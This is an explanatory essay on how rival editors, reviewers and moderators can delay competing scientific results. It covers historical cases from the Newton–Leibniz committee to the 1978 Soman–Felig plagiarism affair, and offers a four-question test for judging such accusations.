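# How gatekeepers of review and publication can delay rival results, and the safeguards against it

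## How a result gains recognition and who can slow it

A scientific result becomes a recognised discovery only after other people have seen it, checked it and credited someone with it. Along the way it must get past gatekeepers, the people or bodies who decide whether it can be reviewed, published or posted. They include journal editors, reviewers, moderators of online archives, officers of learned societies and employers. Many are working scientists, and some have a competing interest, such as a rival paper, theory or product, that gives them a reason to want the result delayed or rejected.

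Complaints about rivals acting as gatekeepers are old. Isaac Newton was president of the Royal Society when it judged his own dispute with Gottfried Leibniz over who invented calculus. Three centuries later, a group of stem-cell researchers complained in an open letter to journals that reviewers were holding up original work. Outsiders find such complaints hard to assess because a paper held back by a rival looks much like one that is merely slow. Telling them apart requires knowing what normally happens to a manuscript and who decides at each stage.

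### Why being first matters

Priority is recognition as the first to have made a discovery. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957) that this recognition is the reward that science offers. Anyone may use a published finding without paying the scientist who made it, so the scientist's reward is credit, which Merton described as "recognition by others of the scientist's distinctive part" in the result. He found priority disputes in the careers of Galileo, Newton, Lavoisier, Faraday and many others. Because bystanders with nothing to gain joined in, he blamed the institution and its rewards more than the vanity of individuals. His reasoning extends to gatekeepers, since the reward that makes an author hurry also gives a rival reviewer or editor a reason to want the paper delayed, even if the rival is not unusually spiteful.

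Few studies have measured what being first is worth. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) did so for structural biology, the field that works out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Scientists there typically deposit each structure in a shared database, the Protein Data Bank, shortly after submitting the paper. The entry stays hidden until about the day of publication, usually two to six months later. Two teams can therefore finish the same protein without knowing of each other, and the database records which one came out first. Hill and Stein identified 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5 percent of all projects. The paper that came second received 21 percent fewer citations than the first. This was a real loss but far from winner-take-all, since the second paper still received about 44 percent of the pair's total citations.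 It was also nearly 20 percent less likely to appear in one of the ten leading journals.

Much of the penalty for publishing second seems to come from gatekeepers. When Hill and Stein allowed for each paper's journal, the citation gap shrank to 4 percent. Readers seem to cite a second paper almost as often as the first once it is in a good journal, but editors and reviewers decide whether it gets there. Scientists on the losing teams also received 20 percent fewer citations to their later work, and novices received 34 percent fewer.

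Scientists fear being scooped more than these numbers warrant. A scientist is scooped when another group publishes the same finding first. The 822 authors Hill and Stein surveyed put the chance of this happening between submission and publication at 27 percent, but in the database it was 3 percent. The respondents also expected the loser to receive 59 percent fewer citations than the winner. A reviewer with a competing paper presumably shares these beliefs and so may greatly overestimate what is at stake. The figures, however, come from a field in which most questions have one right answer. Hill and Stein suggest that the penalty may be smaller in economics, because two papers on a subject are less likely to be substitutes for each other.

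### The path of one manuscript

Suppose a laboratory has worked out the shape of a protein and written up the result. A second laboratory, unknown to the first, is a few weeks behind.

The first gatekeeper may be within the researchers' own organisation. Large physics collaborations, some with thousands of members, require internal approval before anyone posts a paper, though CERN Courier reports that members have occasionally posted without it. Companies often have a contractual right to approve their researchers' papers. University laboratories rarely need such approval, so the protein team could go straight to posting a preprint, a publicly dated paper released before peer review.

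The date a finding becomes public matters because recognition has two parts, which *Priority of discovery in the life sciences* (Vale and Hyman, 2016) calls disclosure and validation. Disclosure happens at one moment, when the finding becomes available to the whole field. Validation is the slow process in which other scientists decide whether the finding is correct and important. By Vale and Hyman's criteria, a disclosure must include the data with an interpretation, describe the methods fully enough for others to repeat the work, sit in a stable and widely recognised place, and carry a time stamp. A preprint can meet all four criteria. Nobody can edit its time stamp afterwards, and *Ten simple rules to consider regarding preprint submission* reports that a preprint usually appears within 24 hours of submission.

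The gatekeepers at arXiv, the main server for physics, mathematics and computer science, are hundreds of volunteer expert moderators. According to arXiv's page *Volunteer Moderators*, if a submission looks acceptable, the moderator does nothing and the paper goes up. Newcomers also need an endorsement from an established author in the field. A refusal is serious in some fields, and Scientific American quotes a common refrain among physicists that "if it's not on arXiv, it doesn't exist." Authors can appeal a refusal, but arXiv asks for patience in its guidance on *Appealing a moderation decision* because appeals can be complicated and slow.

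By contrast, four in five of the structural biologists Hill and Stein surveyed rarely or never circulate findings before journal publication. If the protein team does the same, the journal controls disclosure of the team's result as well as validation, and each week of review gives the second laboratory more time to catch up.

*Reviewing manuscripts for scientific journals* (Forero, Glatt and Oermann, 2025) describes what happens after a paper is submitted. The publisher's staff screen the file, then an editor reads the paper and either sends it out for review or rejects it at once. Editors call this desk rejection, and it happens more often at journals with high impact factors. For papers that go to review, the editor commonly has to invite reviewers in several rounds. Two reports are usual, and journals commonly allow two to four weeks for each. The editor then rejects the paper or returns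 it for revision. A revised version generally goes back to the same reviewers, sometimes more than once, so a single reviewer may get several chances to delay one paper. The editor makes the final decision, and the journal sets the publication date.

According to Vale and Hyman, a paper can take from a few weeks to more than two years to go from submission to publication. When they wrote, few journals published the version first submitted, so they argued that the submission date could not serve as the date of disclosure. The protein team may therefore finish and submit first but still come second. Hill and Stein note that, at this late stage, scientists in many ways do not control the timing of release.

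When a rival publishes first, a paper's chances of acceptance depend heavily on how far along it is. In Hill and Stein's data, leading journals rarely if ever accepted a paper if another team had published the finding before it was submitted to that journal, but they did accept some papers that were already well advanced in review. Some journals now offer scoop protection, a promise not to reject a paper because a similar one appeared after a stated date, usually the date of submission. *A guide to preprinting for early-career researchers* records that EMBO Press, PLOS and eLife count from the date of the preprint.

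Publishing a result doesn't settle who gets credit for it. Vale and Hyman point out that science has no appointed judges of priority except prize committees, which consider a tiny fraction of all work. Otherwise, scientists decide who gets credit by choosing which paper to cite, and reputation influences those choices. In the races Hill and Stein studied, a well-known laboratory received 65 percent of the pair's citations when it beat an obscure one, but an obscure laboratory received only 46 percent when it beat a well-known one.

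This sequence is more recent than many people suppose. Moxham and Fyfe (2017), in *The Royal Society and the Prehistory of Peer Review, 1665–1965*, found that the term "peer review" dates only from the early 1970s. From 1752 the Royal Society had a Committee of Papers, which voted by secret ballot on what to print. But a paper reached the committee only if a fellow had vouched for it and the president and officers had given it time at a meeting. Most of the selection therefore took place before the vote and left little trace. The Society formalised the use of expert referees in 1832.

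### Why rivals judge each other's work

Editors choose reviewers for their knowledge of the subject. When a paper reports a protein's structure, the people best able to spot an error are those who have tried to solve that structure or a similar one, and some of them are still trying. An editor who excluded them all would avoid the competing interest but might get reports from people who miss the error.

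Editors often cannot see a reviewer's competing interest because the reviewer's laboratory has not announced its work. The usual advice on conflicts of interest also helps editors spot friends more than rivals. Forero and colleagues give as examples a recent collaboration with one of the authors and a financial stake, but neither describes a reviewer with a half-written paper on the same protein. Under single-blind review, the reviewer knows who the authors are but they do not know who the reviewer is, so a team that suspects a competitor is usually guessing.

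A rival can still be a good reviewer. Someone who has spent three years studying a protein knows which mistakes are easy to make with it, and a competitor's objection can be correct.

### Ways to hold a result back

The examples in this table are invented.

| Method | Gatekeeper | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Picking hostile reviewers | Editor | An editor sends a paper that contradicts her theory to two of her closest allies. |
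| Sitting on a report | Reviewer | A reviewer reads the paper in a day and files his report ten weeks later, after submitting his own. |
| Demanding needless experiments | Reviewer or editor | A reviewer insists on a six-month mouse study that could not change the conclusion. |
| Rejecting as "not new" | Editor, reviewer or moderator | An editor turns down a proof because someone once stated the conjecture at a workshop. |
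| Using confidential content to speed one's own work | Reviewer | A reviewer takes a purification recipe from the manuscript and finishes her own structure first. |
| Fixing the order of publication | Editor | An editor accepts two papers on the same day and prints his former student's three months earlier. |
| Controlling the body that settles priority | Society officer or prize committee | A society's president appoints the panel that will rule on his own claim. |
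| Refusing entry to a preprint server | Moderator | A moderator declines a paper a week before her own group posts the same result. |
| Withholding contractual approval | Employer or funder | A drug company leaves an unwelcome paper in legal review until its own product is on sale. |

Some of these methods leave evidence that an outsider can examine. A demand for more experiments, or a verdict of "not new", comes with written reasons that another expert can judge. A late report or an approval that never arrives comes with no reasons and could have almost any explanation. Copying can change who finishes first without slowing the authors, because it speeds up the copier. A copier who also delays the report gains a further advantage.

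A preprint makes delaying methods that depend on a journal much less effective. If the protein team has posted one, a reviewer can still delay publication, but the result is already public and anyone can look up who came first. A preprint doesn't help when an employer withholds approval or a moderator declines the paper, since both act before there is a public date.

### Obstruction, conviction and slowness

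Suppose a reviewer sends the protein team a report six weeks late and asks for another experiment. The reviewer may belong to the second laboratory and be deliberately obstructing the team to gain those six weeks.

A reviewer may also delay a result because it contradicts her own theory. She may have argued for ten years that proteins of a certain family work in pairs, and the manuscript shows one working alone. She thinks the authors have made a mistake, and she asks for a check she would not have asked of a paper that agreed with her. Even so, she could truthfully say that she had only the science in mind.

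A slow review may also have an innocent cause. Three other people may have turned the editor down before the reviewer accepted, and she may then have been busy teaching. Such delays are very common. Forero and colleagues cite an analysis of 19 journals at which more than 113,000 of some 180,000 invited reviewers did not accept. Original work may also wait longer for acceptance, whoever reviews it. Vale and Hyman observe that the most novel discoveries often take the longest to win acknowledgement, and that reviewers have rejected papers that later changed their fields. The early rejection of a famous paper is therefore weak evidence that a rival obstructed it.

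Obstruction and conviction are the harder pair to tell apart, because both can produce the same report. Editors can't see a reviewer's motives, but conduct sometimes reveals them. A reviewer weakens her claim to good faith if she hides a competing manuscript of her own, or if she demands an experiment from opponents that she waives for allies. The double standard is weaker evidence, since people can apply one without noticing. The authors face the same delay either way, but the remedies differ. Obstruction calls for sanctions, conviction for another reviewer who does not share the theory, and slowness for reminders and a larger pool of reviewers.

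### Four questions for an alleged case

An accusation that a gatekeeper held back a rival's result can be broken into four questions:

1. Did the gatekeeper hold a competing interest?
2. Did the gatekeeper know of the rival result at the time?
3. Did the gatekeeper have power at that step?
4. Did the gatekeeper cause a delay that would not have happened anyway?

A competing interest is usually the easiest thing to establish, since the gatekeeper's own papers, patents or public positions tend to show it. Many accusations go no further, but almost every competent reviewer in a small field has a competing interest, so showing that one exists proves very little.

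A reviewer who has read the manuscript can be presumed to know about the result. An editor who scheduled an issue months ahead, or a society officer who never saw the letter, is less certain to have known about it. A reviewer has only the power to advise, and the editor can overrule the advice or find someone else. But an editor who waits for a missing report in practice lets the reviewer decide how long the process takes. A famous opponent who attacked the result in public but had no say over its publication does not count as having power over it, however much harm the attack did.

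Answering the fourth question requires comparing what happened with what would otherwise have happened. The delay a rival caused is often shorter than the time the rival took. Suppose the rival took twelve weeks over the report on the protein and the other reviewer took eight. If the editor was waiting for both reports, the rival delayed the authors by four weeks. If the other reviewer had also taken twelve, the rival would have caused no delay. Similarly, if both reviewers independently asked for a new experiment, the authors would have had to do it even without the rival's request.

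The four questions do not cover intent. If a reviewer meets all four, her competing interest slowed the result, even if she sincerely believed the paper was wrong and did not mean to obstruct anyone. A reviewer who copied from a manuscript committed misconduct even if she did not delay it. Answering the fourth question properly requires the dates of the invitations, the reports and the editor's letters, which journals usually keep confidential.

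## Disputes in learned societies and early journals

Confidential papers from old disputes often become public after everyone involved has died, so historians can now read Newton's drafts and the verdicts of Victorian referees. The four disputes below, from 1712 to 1911, differ in how well such documents support the accusation.

### Newton, Leibniz and the committee of 1712

Calculus gives general rules for finding the slope of a curve at any point and the area beneath it. Historians now agree on the order of events, according to Guicciardini (2017) in *The Newton–Leibniz Calculus Controversy, 1708–1730*. Newton arrived at his version, the method of fluxions, in the mid-1660s. Leibniz found his differential and integral calculus independently in Paris between 1672 and 1676. He published first, starting in 1684 in the *Acta Eruditorum*, a journal that, according to the Edward Worth Library's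 *Newton and Leibniz*, he had helped to found.

Newton released his work in fragments. Cardona (2000), in *The Newton-Leibniz Priority Dispute*, traces a manuscript that a colleague sent in 1669, without telling Newton, to John Collins, who corresponded widely on mathematics from London. Collins kept a copy and circulated the work in England and on the Continent, also without asking Newton. Leibniz saw it when he visited Collins in 1676 and took thirteen pages of notes on infinite series but none on the calculus, possibly because he already had his own method. Newton also wrote to Leibniz twice that year. He indicated that he could find tangents and areas but hid the method in anagrams, which could later prove what he had known without revealing it at the time. John Wallis printed a short account of fluxions in 1693, but Newton's own treatise came out only in 1704, as an appendix to his *Opticks*,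 after he had waited nearly forty years to publish, compared with about nine for Leibniz.

For a long time neither man pressed a claim to priority. In the first edition of his *Principia*, Newton wrote that Leibniz had told him of a method hardly different from his own except in words and symbols. Leibniz's two articles of the 1680s did not mention Newton. The quarrel became formal after 1708, when John Keill, an Oxford mathematician, wrote in the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions* that Newton had discovered the method first and that Leibniz had published it later under another name and in other symbols. Leibniz, a fellow of the Society, demanded an apology. In December 1711 he asked the Society, of which Newton had been president since 1703, to protect him from Keill's "empty and unjust braying".

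The Society appointed a committee on 6 March 1712, and Newton secretly guided it. History of Information says he picked its members from among his supporters. The committee had a draft report within about fifty days and gave away printed copies early in 1713. The report, the *Commercium Epistolicum*, named Newton the "first inventor" and strongly suggested that Leibniz had learned enough from letters and visits to London to pass the method off as his own. All the letters it relied on came from Newton, the Society or William Jones, a mathematics tutor who collected manuscripts. Guicciardini finds compelling evidence that Newton was the report's principal author. Newton wrote the preface, chose the extracts and added the footnotes, which Guicciardini calls "highly tendentious".

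In 1715 Newton published an unsigned "Account" of the report in the *Philosophical Transactions*. Readers who trusted the Society saw a committee's finding and then an apparently separate review that agreed with it. In a manuscript that The Newton Project has transcribed, the writer dismisses an anonymous German leaflet of July 1713 as the opinion of "a nameless Mathematician" and sets against it the judgment of the Society's committee, as though Newton had played no part in it.

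In 1705 Leibniz anonymously reviewed Newton's *Opticks* in the *Acta Eruditorum* and compared Newton to Honoré Fabri, who had a reputation for plagiarism.

By the four-question test, Newton had a competing interest, knew of Leibniz's work and held power over the committee. But he did not delay a result, because both methods were in print before the committee met. He harmed Leibniz's reputation by taking control of the committee that decided who deserved the credit. Most of the delay was to Newton's own work, and he caused it himself. If he had printed his method in the 1670s, the Society would have had very little to judge.

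But even an honest committee would have struggled with the question. The report described the two methods as "one and the same" apart from name and notation. Guicciardini explains that historians now treat them as two systems with different basic concepts, and that most no longer credit any one person with discovering the calculus.

### Waterston and the manuscript the Society kept

The Society later renounced verdicts of this kind. According to Moxham and Fyfe, every part of the *Transactions* from 1752 carried a notice that the Society would never give an opinion "as a body" on any subject that came before it. It still had to choose which papers to print, and in 1830 two of its fellows attacked its method. Charles Babbage published proposals that the Committee of Papers should take time to examine papers carefully, since it usually voted from an abstract, without discussion. Augustus Granville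 argued that a committee of at most 21 people could not judge work in every science.

The Society responded in 1832 by requiring written reports from referees. At first it expected a paper's referees to agree on a joint report, and it made the favourable ones public. It gave up both practices within a year. Referees then reported separately, and the Society kept their names and reports confidential, although it did not allow authors to be anonymous. The system remained unsettled through the 1830s and 1840s, with reports ranging from a single sentence to twenty closely written pages and referees unsure whether to offer criticism or only a recommendation.

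John James Waterston, a Scottish engineer who taught naval cadets in Bombay, encountered this system in 1845. Waterston was not a fellow, so Francis Beaufort, his former chief at the Admiralty, had to present his paper. The paper treated a gas as a cloud of tiny elastic particles that exert pressure by striking the walls of the container and move faster when the gas is hotter. Waterston concluded that, in a mixture of gases, the average squared speed of each kind of particle is inversely proportional to its weight, so all kinds have the same average energy of motion. According to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Waterston, John James* (2008), this was the first statement of what physicists now call the equipartition theorem. Because of a numerical slip, the paper gave 4/3 instead of 5/3 for a ratio that experimenters could measure.

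The Society heard the paper on 5 March 1846, and its Committee of Papers then consulted two referees. Bushell (2023), who helps to run the Society's archive, quotes both verdicts from it in *Every cloud*. John Lubbock, an astronomer, called the paper "nothing but nonsense". Baden Powell, professor of geometry at Oxford, acknowledged the author's mathematical skill but thought his opening hypothesis an unsatisfactory basis for a theory. The archive's catalogue entries for *Referee's report by John William Lubbock* and *Referee's report by Baden Powell* record that neither man recommended publication. The Society printed a very short abstract and filed the manuscript.

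Neither referee appears to have been a rival. Bushell and the dictionary mention no competing theory of gases by either man, and Bushell attributes the rejection to doubts about whether atoms existed. The dictionary calls the verdicts rather harsh, because by 1845 many scientists already accepted that heat and mechanical energy were related. But a physicist could accept that and still doubt that the particles of a gas fly about freely. The engineer and physicist William Rankine, one of the few to respond to Waterston, preferred a theory of rotating vortices. Mendoza, a physicist who traced the history of the kinetic theory, thought that theory "not at all obviously correct" and stressed the opposition it had to overcome.

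In 1866 the Society asked William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, to review James Clerk Maxwell's paper on the dynamical theory of gases. According to the archive's summary of *Referee's report by William Thomson, 1st Baron Kelvin*, he recommended publishing the paper although he thought its conclusion was wrong and wanted Maxwell to warn readers about it. Maxwell was by then an established physicist, so the contrast may owe as much to his standing as to Thomson's fairness.

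The refusal did so much damage because the Society kept the paper. Under its rules, a paper read at a meeting became the Society's property, and the author could not have it back. The University of Maryland's *Neglected Pioneers* compares Waterston with John Herapath, who had offered the Society a similar theory in 1820. The president, the chemist Humphry Davy, disliked Herapath's paper, but someone advised Herapath to withdraw it before it was read at a meeting. He did, and an independent journal, the *Annals of Philosophy*, published it in 1821. Nobody warned Waterston, who was in India and had sent off his only copy.

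Waterston wrote in June 1846 to ask for the manuscript of his rejected paper so that he could submit it elsewhere. The Society refused but offered to have a copy made at his expense. He could still have paid for the copy and tried another journal, but by keeping the manuscript the Society made it much harder for him to submit the paper anywhere else.

Waterston kept trying to draw attention to the theory. In 1851 he circulated a twelve-page outline and spoke at the British Association, whose printed summary of his talk stated the law of equal energies. Hardly anyone took notice. A correspondent told Maxwell about the early work in 1876, but Maxwell seems to have taken no interest. Waterston disappeared in 1883 and may have drowned. In 1891 Lord Rayleigh, then secretary of the Royal Society, found a mention of the old manuscript in Waterston's 1858 paper on sound and retrieved the manuscript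 from the archive. It appeared in the *Transactions* in 1892, 47 years after the Society had received it. In his introduction, reprinted in *On the Physics of Media* (1902), Rayleigh remarked that the paper had been accessible all along and had gone "absolutely unnoticed". He thought an unknown author would do better to make a name with modest work before attempting anything so ambitious, a defence of the Society that Bushell finds absurd.

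The refusal probably delayed physics by much less than 47 years, because August Krönig, Rudolf Clausius and Maxwell revived the theory between 1856 and 1860. According to the dictionary, Rayleigh and modern commentators estimated that publication in the 1840s would have advanced the subject by ten or fifteen years. The estimate holds only if physicists would have taken up the paper. Herapath's experience suggests they would not have, since most scientists ignored him even after a respectable journal published his work. Waterston might have done better, because his theory was more nearly correct than Herapath's and the *Transactions* had more prestige, but nobody can say how much better.

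Waterston's case therefore fails the first of the four questions. The referees had the power to keep the paper out, and they delayed its full publication for decades, but there is no sign that either had a competing interest. The Society's rule about manuscripts lengthened the delay, but it also preserved a dated copy of the paper, without which Rayleigh would have had nothing to publish.

### Kronecker and Cantor at Crelle's Journal

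Unlike Waterston's referees, who had no known stake in the theory they judged, Leopold Kronecker, a powerful mathematician in Berlin, had a stake in the fate of Georg Cantor's work. He believed that all of mathematics should rest on the counting numbers, and he regarded the completed infinite collections Cantor used as illegitimate.

In 1877 Cantor, who taught at the provincial university of Halle, proved that the points of a square can be paired off one by one with the points of a line. One way to pair them is to describe each point of the square by two decimals and interleave their digits, so that 0.13 and 0.24 become 0.1234, although numbers with two decimal forms need extra care. The square therefore has no more points than the line, despite its extra dimension. The result astonished Cantor. He sent it to *Crelle's Journal*, one of the leading mathematical journals, which published it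 in 1878.

Quanta Magazine's *The Man Who Stole Infinity* (2026) gives the usual account of what happened in between. According to the article, Kronecker, who was on the journal's editorial board, used all his influence to delay the review, and the paper appeared only after several months, after Karl Weierstrass and others stepped in on Cantor's behalf. The article cites no letter or editorial record for this. It also describes a longer campaign, in which Kronecker called Cantor a "corruptor of the youth" and in 1883 blocked his appointment to a post in Berlin. Those actions could have damaged Cantor's career, but they have no bearing on how long the journal held the paper.

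In *Kronecker's Place in History*, Edwards found "little evidence" of the hostility that other writers attribute to Kronecker. Kronecker rejected Weierstrass's use of infinity as well as Cantor's, even though Weierstrass had been a close friend, and he insisted that mathematical disagreements should not affect personal relations. Edwards also points out that Cantor fell out with many other people, including some of his supporters, and attributes this partly to a strain of paranoia. Edwards says he wants to restore Kronecker's reputation, and he does not discuss the 1877 paper or its delay. He gives reasons to doubt that Kronecker was a bully, but he doesn't establish that Kronecker did not interfere with this paper.

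Only the first of the test's four questions has a clear answer. Kronecker had a competing interest, since his whole view of mathematics conflicted with Cantor's. As a board member, he could very well have known of the paper. His power over it is harder to judge. The Jewish Encyclopedia's *Kronecker, Leopold* describes him as one of the journal's editors, first with Weierstrass and later alone, but gives no dates. Carl Wilhelm Borchardt had become editor in 1855, so Kronecker may have had to work through him in 1877.

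The delay is the weakest part of the accusation against Kronecker. Cantor's result was in print at most about a year and a half after he obtained it, which would not be unusual even today. Kronecker may have added some months to that, but nobody can tell how many without knowing how long the journal took to publish other papers that year. If he did hold it up, he most likely did so because he believed the work was unsound, since he said the same of a friend's work.

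Kronecker may have had a greater effect on a paper he did not delay. In 1873 Cantor exchanged letters about infinite collections with the mathematician Richard Dedekind, whom Kronecker disliked for having beaten him to an important result. Dedekind sent Cantor a proof that the algebraic numbers, the solutions of ordinary algebraic equations, can be counted off one by one like the whole numbers. He also simplified Cantor's proof that the points on a line cannot be counted this way. Cantor published both proofs in *Crelle's Journal* in 1874 under his name alone, with a title that mentioned only the algebraic numbers. In 2025 Demian Goos, a mathematician and journalist, found Dedekind's letter of 30 November 1873 containing the proof about algebraic numbers, which historians had believed lost.

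Quanta Magazine explains both the title and the missing credit as precautions against Kronecker. On this account, Cantor feared that the journal might never publish a paper that openly announced different sizes of infinity and carried Dedekind's name. This is an inference about his motives, and a wish for sole credit would explain the missing name equally well. But if this account is right, Kronecker's reputation was enough to change what Cantor wrote and whom he credited, even though Kronecker had done nothing to the paper. An outsider who looked only for delays would miss this effect.

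### Brouwer, Lebesgue and what an editor passed on

Cantor showed that the points of a square can be paired one-to-one with the points of a line, which made it unclear what the difference in their dimensions means. Cantor and Dedekind suspected that the answer involved continuity. Cantor's pairing scatters neighbouring points, and they wanted to prove that no pairing that keeps neighbours together can match spaces of different dimension. This problem is called the invariance of dimension.

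Johnson recounts in *The Problem of the Invariance of Dimension* that several mathematicians attempted a proof soon after Cantor's paper appeared. In 1890 Giuseppe Peano made the problem look harder by constructing a continuous curve that passes through every point of a square. The curve passes through some points more than once, so it did not disprove the conjecture, but it showed that continuity alone does not preserve dimension. There was still no general proof at the turn of the century. The Dutch mathematician L.E.J. Brouwer found one in 1910 and sent it to *Mathematische Annalen*.

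Otto Blumenthal, one of the journal's editors, then talked to Henri Lebesgue in Paris about Brouwer's proof, which the *Annalen* had yet to publish. Lebesgue recalls the conversation, from "the other day", in a letter to Blumenthal that the journal printed as *Sur la non-applicabilité de deux domaines appartenant respectivement à des espaces*. He had replied to Blumenthal by outlining several proofs of the same theorem, and he sent the simplest of them with the letter. Brouwer's paper, *Beweis der Invarianz der Dimensionenzahl* (1911), occupies pages 161 to 165 of the volume, and Lebesgue's letter begins on page 166.

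Blumenthal had thus told a potential competitor that the problem was solved, who had solved it and where the proof would appear. Even if he said nothing about the method, this was useful information, because a mathematician who knows that a theorem has been proved can work on it with far more confidence than one who fears it may be false. Nothing in Lebesgue's letter suggests that he had seen Brouwer's argument, and he presents the proofs as his own. He may have had them before the conversation, but he mentioned no earlier publication or dated manuscript that would prove it.

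Blumenthal had power over Brouwer's paper but no apparent rival result, while Lebesgue had a competing interest but no power over publication. There is no sign of a delay either, since Brouwer's proof appeared the year after he made it and came before Lebesgue's in the same volume. But because of the editor's indiscretion, what had been the undisputed first solution to a problem more than thirty years old was published alongside a rival. Brouwer later challenged Lebesgue's proof as inadequate, and the two men quarrelled over it.

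Lebesgue at least acknowledged how he had heard of Brouwer's work. If he had sent his proof as an ordinary article, without mentioning the conversation, later readers would probably have thought the two papers were a coincidence.

### Resistance without rivalry

Newton's is the only one of these cases with clear evidence that a gatekeeper used his office to advance his own claim. Waterston's referees seem to have had nothing to gain, and Kronecker, if he acted at all, probably did so from conviction. The American sociologist Bernard Barber gave a general account of such opposition in *Resistance by Scientists to Scientific Discovery* (1961). He observed that historians had written a good deal about religious and ideological resistance to new findings, but much less about resistance by scientists.

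Barber traced this resistance to ordinary features of scientific life. Scientists judge a new claim by the theories they already hold and by their convictions about method, such as how much mathematics a physical theory should contain. Their religious beliefs may also be at stake. Other causes are social, such as eminent scientists discounting the work of obscure ones and specialists distrusting outsiders. Barber also listed rivalry between schools of thought, but only as one cause among several.

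His categories fit the two rejected theories of gases well. According to the University of Maryland's account, although Davy already believed that heat was molecular motion, he found the derivations in Herapath's paper hard to follow and would have preferred a less mathematical treatment, closer to observation. He also objected to the implication that there is a lowest possible temperature. Waterston had the further disadvantages of being unknown and far away. The same account blames the Society for turning away theories that contradicted established doctrine and authors without reputations. The Society could do this even if no referee had a competing result.

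Barber's argument does not exonerate gatekeepers who also have a rival theory. Kronecker's convictions and his interests both gave him reason to oppose the work. But scientists with no stake can also call a sound paper nonsense, as Lubbock did, so a rival's hostile report is not in itself evidence that rivalry motivated it.

The cases that people remember are also a biased sample, and all four here involve results that turned out to be important. By the 1850s, according to Moxham and Fyfe, the *Transactions* was printing only about 30 percent of the papers the Society received. Many of the rest must have been minor or mistaken, and no later secretary of the Society retrieved them from the archive. Anyone who searches for opposition to famous discoveries will therefore find many foolish rejections and hardly any sensible ones.

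The surviving record can also understate obstruction, because obstruction that succeeded completely may have left no trace. A fellow of the Royal Society who declined to present an outsider's paper did not have to write a report. If the author then gave up, the archive would hold no manuscript. Waterston's case came to light because the Society had kept his paper, he had mentioned it in print, and Rayleigh, who had access to the archive, followed up the reference.

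Surviving cases often reach the public through the winner's admirers. Early biographies of Cantor, written by his mathematical disciples, praised his genius and passed over Dedekind's contribution. Edwards believes that Kronecker suffered in a similar way, since most mathematicians came to accept Cantor's methods and historians took their side. These old disputes can therefore show how a gatekeeper might hold back a rival, but not how often it happens. Estimating that would require records of ordinary submissions, including forgotten rejected papers.

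## Disputes in modern peer review

Modern journals keep detailed records of each submission but rarely let outsiders see them. In a few disputes since the late 1970s, a determined complainant, a lawsuit or a government inquiry has exposed some of those records. The evidence is strongest for a paper on anorexia that a Yale laboratory reviewed in 1978, weaker for a French paper on the AIDS virus, weaker still for a gene sequence over which two companies went to court, and weakest for a 2009 complaint in which stem-cell researchers named nobody.

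### The anorexia manuscript

In November 1978 Helena Wachslicht-Rodbard, a young researcher at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), sent a paper to *The New England Journal of Medicine*. She and her colleagues had measured how much insulin the blood cells of patients with anorexia nervosa bound. The cells bound more than normal when the patients were starving, and closer to the normal amount once they could eat again. Hunt (1981), in *A Fraud That Shook the World of Science*, reconstructed what happened to the paper from the journal's files, university documents and interviews with several people involved.

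The journal consulted three anonymous reviewers. One was Philip Felig, chief of endocrinology research at the Yale School of Medicine, who was close to finishing an almost identical study with a junior colleague, Vijay Soman. Felig asked Soman to comment on the manuscript, looked it over himself and recommended rejection. He did not tell the editor, Arnold Relman, about the competing study. After two and a half months the journal told Wachslicht-Rodbard that it would consider a revised version.

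Some days later *The American Journal of Medicine* asked Jesse Roth, the head of her laboratory, to review a manuscript by Soman and Felig on the same subject, and Roth passed it to her. She found about 60 words identical to her own, along with a formula she had devised for the number of insulin receptors on each cell. She reread the comments on her paper and worked out that Felig was the reviewer who wanted it rejected. Two journals had each asked one laboratory to review the other's work, which is not surprising in so small a field. Without that coincidence, she might not have noticed the copying until both papers were in print.

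She returned her revised paper to Relman with copies of both manuscripts, the matching passages underlined, and a letter accusing the Yale pair of plagiarism. Felig assured Relman that he had judged her paper on its merits and that his own work was complete before hers arrived. He later told Hunt that the study had been nearing completion at the time. Both statements could be true if the experiments were finished but the paper was not. Soman admitted to Felig that he had kept a copy of her manuscript, borrowed phrases from it and based a calculation on her equation. He said he was uncomfortable writing in English and felt pressure to publish soon.

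Felig and Roth, friends since boyhood, agreed privately that the Yale paper would say Wachslicht-Rodbard's work came first and would appear only after hers. Felig would also withhold it for as long as anyone had reasonable doubts about its independence. Wachslicht-Rodbard refused to co-sign the letter setting out these terms. She had begun to suspect that the Yale study had never taken place, partly because its measurements lay almost perfectly on the expected curve.

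In March 1979 she asked the dean of the Yale medical school, Robert Berliner, for an audit. Berliner asked Felig, one of the two accused, to verify the work. Felig asked Soman, the other, who produced a list of patients and some sheets of averages. Felig looked no further, and Berliner wrote to her that there was "no question" the studies had been done as described. When she hinted that she might denounce the pair at a scientific meeting in May, Roth and Felig agreed to appoint an independent auditor, but the man they chose never found time to visit Yale. She left the NIH, and the Yale paper came out in January 1980.

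She protested to Roth again, and this time he and Felig sent Jeffrey Flier, a diabetes researcher at Harvard, whose audit took about three hours. Soman showed him charts for five of the six patients and raw measurements that could not have produced the published curve. He then admitted that he had altered some data and suppressed others. The sixth patient turned out not to have had anorexia. Soman told Flier that he had been under great pressure to publish quickly to obtain priority.

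Soman agreed to resign in February 1980. The next month a second auditor, Jerrold Olefsky, examined 14 papers by Soman and colleagues and could clear only two. After a meeting in May, journals began receiving letters withdrawing 12 papers, eight of which bore Felig's name. Felig moved to Columbia University in June to chair its department of medicine. In July a committee there criticised him for, among other things, "poor judgment, if not negligence" in his handling of the review, and he resigned too. Nobody found him personally responsible for fraud, and Yale later took him back as a tenured professor, though without his endowed chair.

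No other modern case is as well documented. Felig had a competing interest, had read the rival paper and could influence whether it was published, and he conceded to Hunt that he should at least have told Relman about the conflict. The evidence that he delayed her is much weaker. Nothing shows that his report was late, and the editors wanted changes in response to all three reviews, so she would probably have had to revise even without his. The editors also did not follow his recommendation, and they scheduled her revised paper for early publication. If they had followed it, she would have had to start again at another journal while the Yale paper went ahead, which could have delayed her by months.

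Soman confessed to copying and to falsifying data, but he could not explain why Felig recommended rejection. Felig's friends told Hunt that Felig was careless and had taken on too much. Less sympathetic colleagues thought that he might, at worst, have tried to beat Wachslicht-Rodbard into print by grossly unethical means. The review alone is not enough to establish which view is right. Felig also argued, correctly, that journals choose reviewers for their special knowledge, but this does not explain his silence about the competing study.

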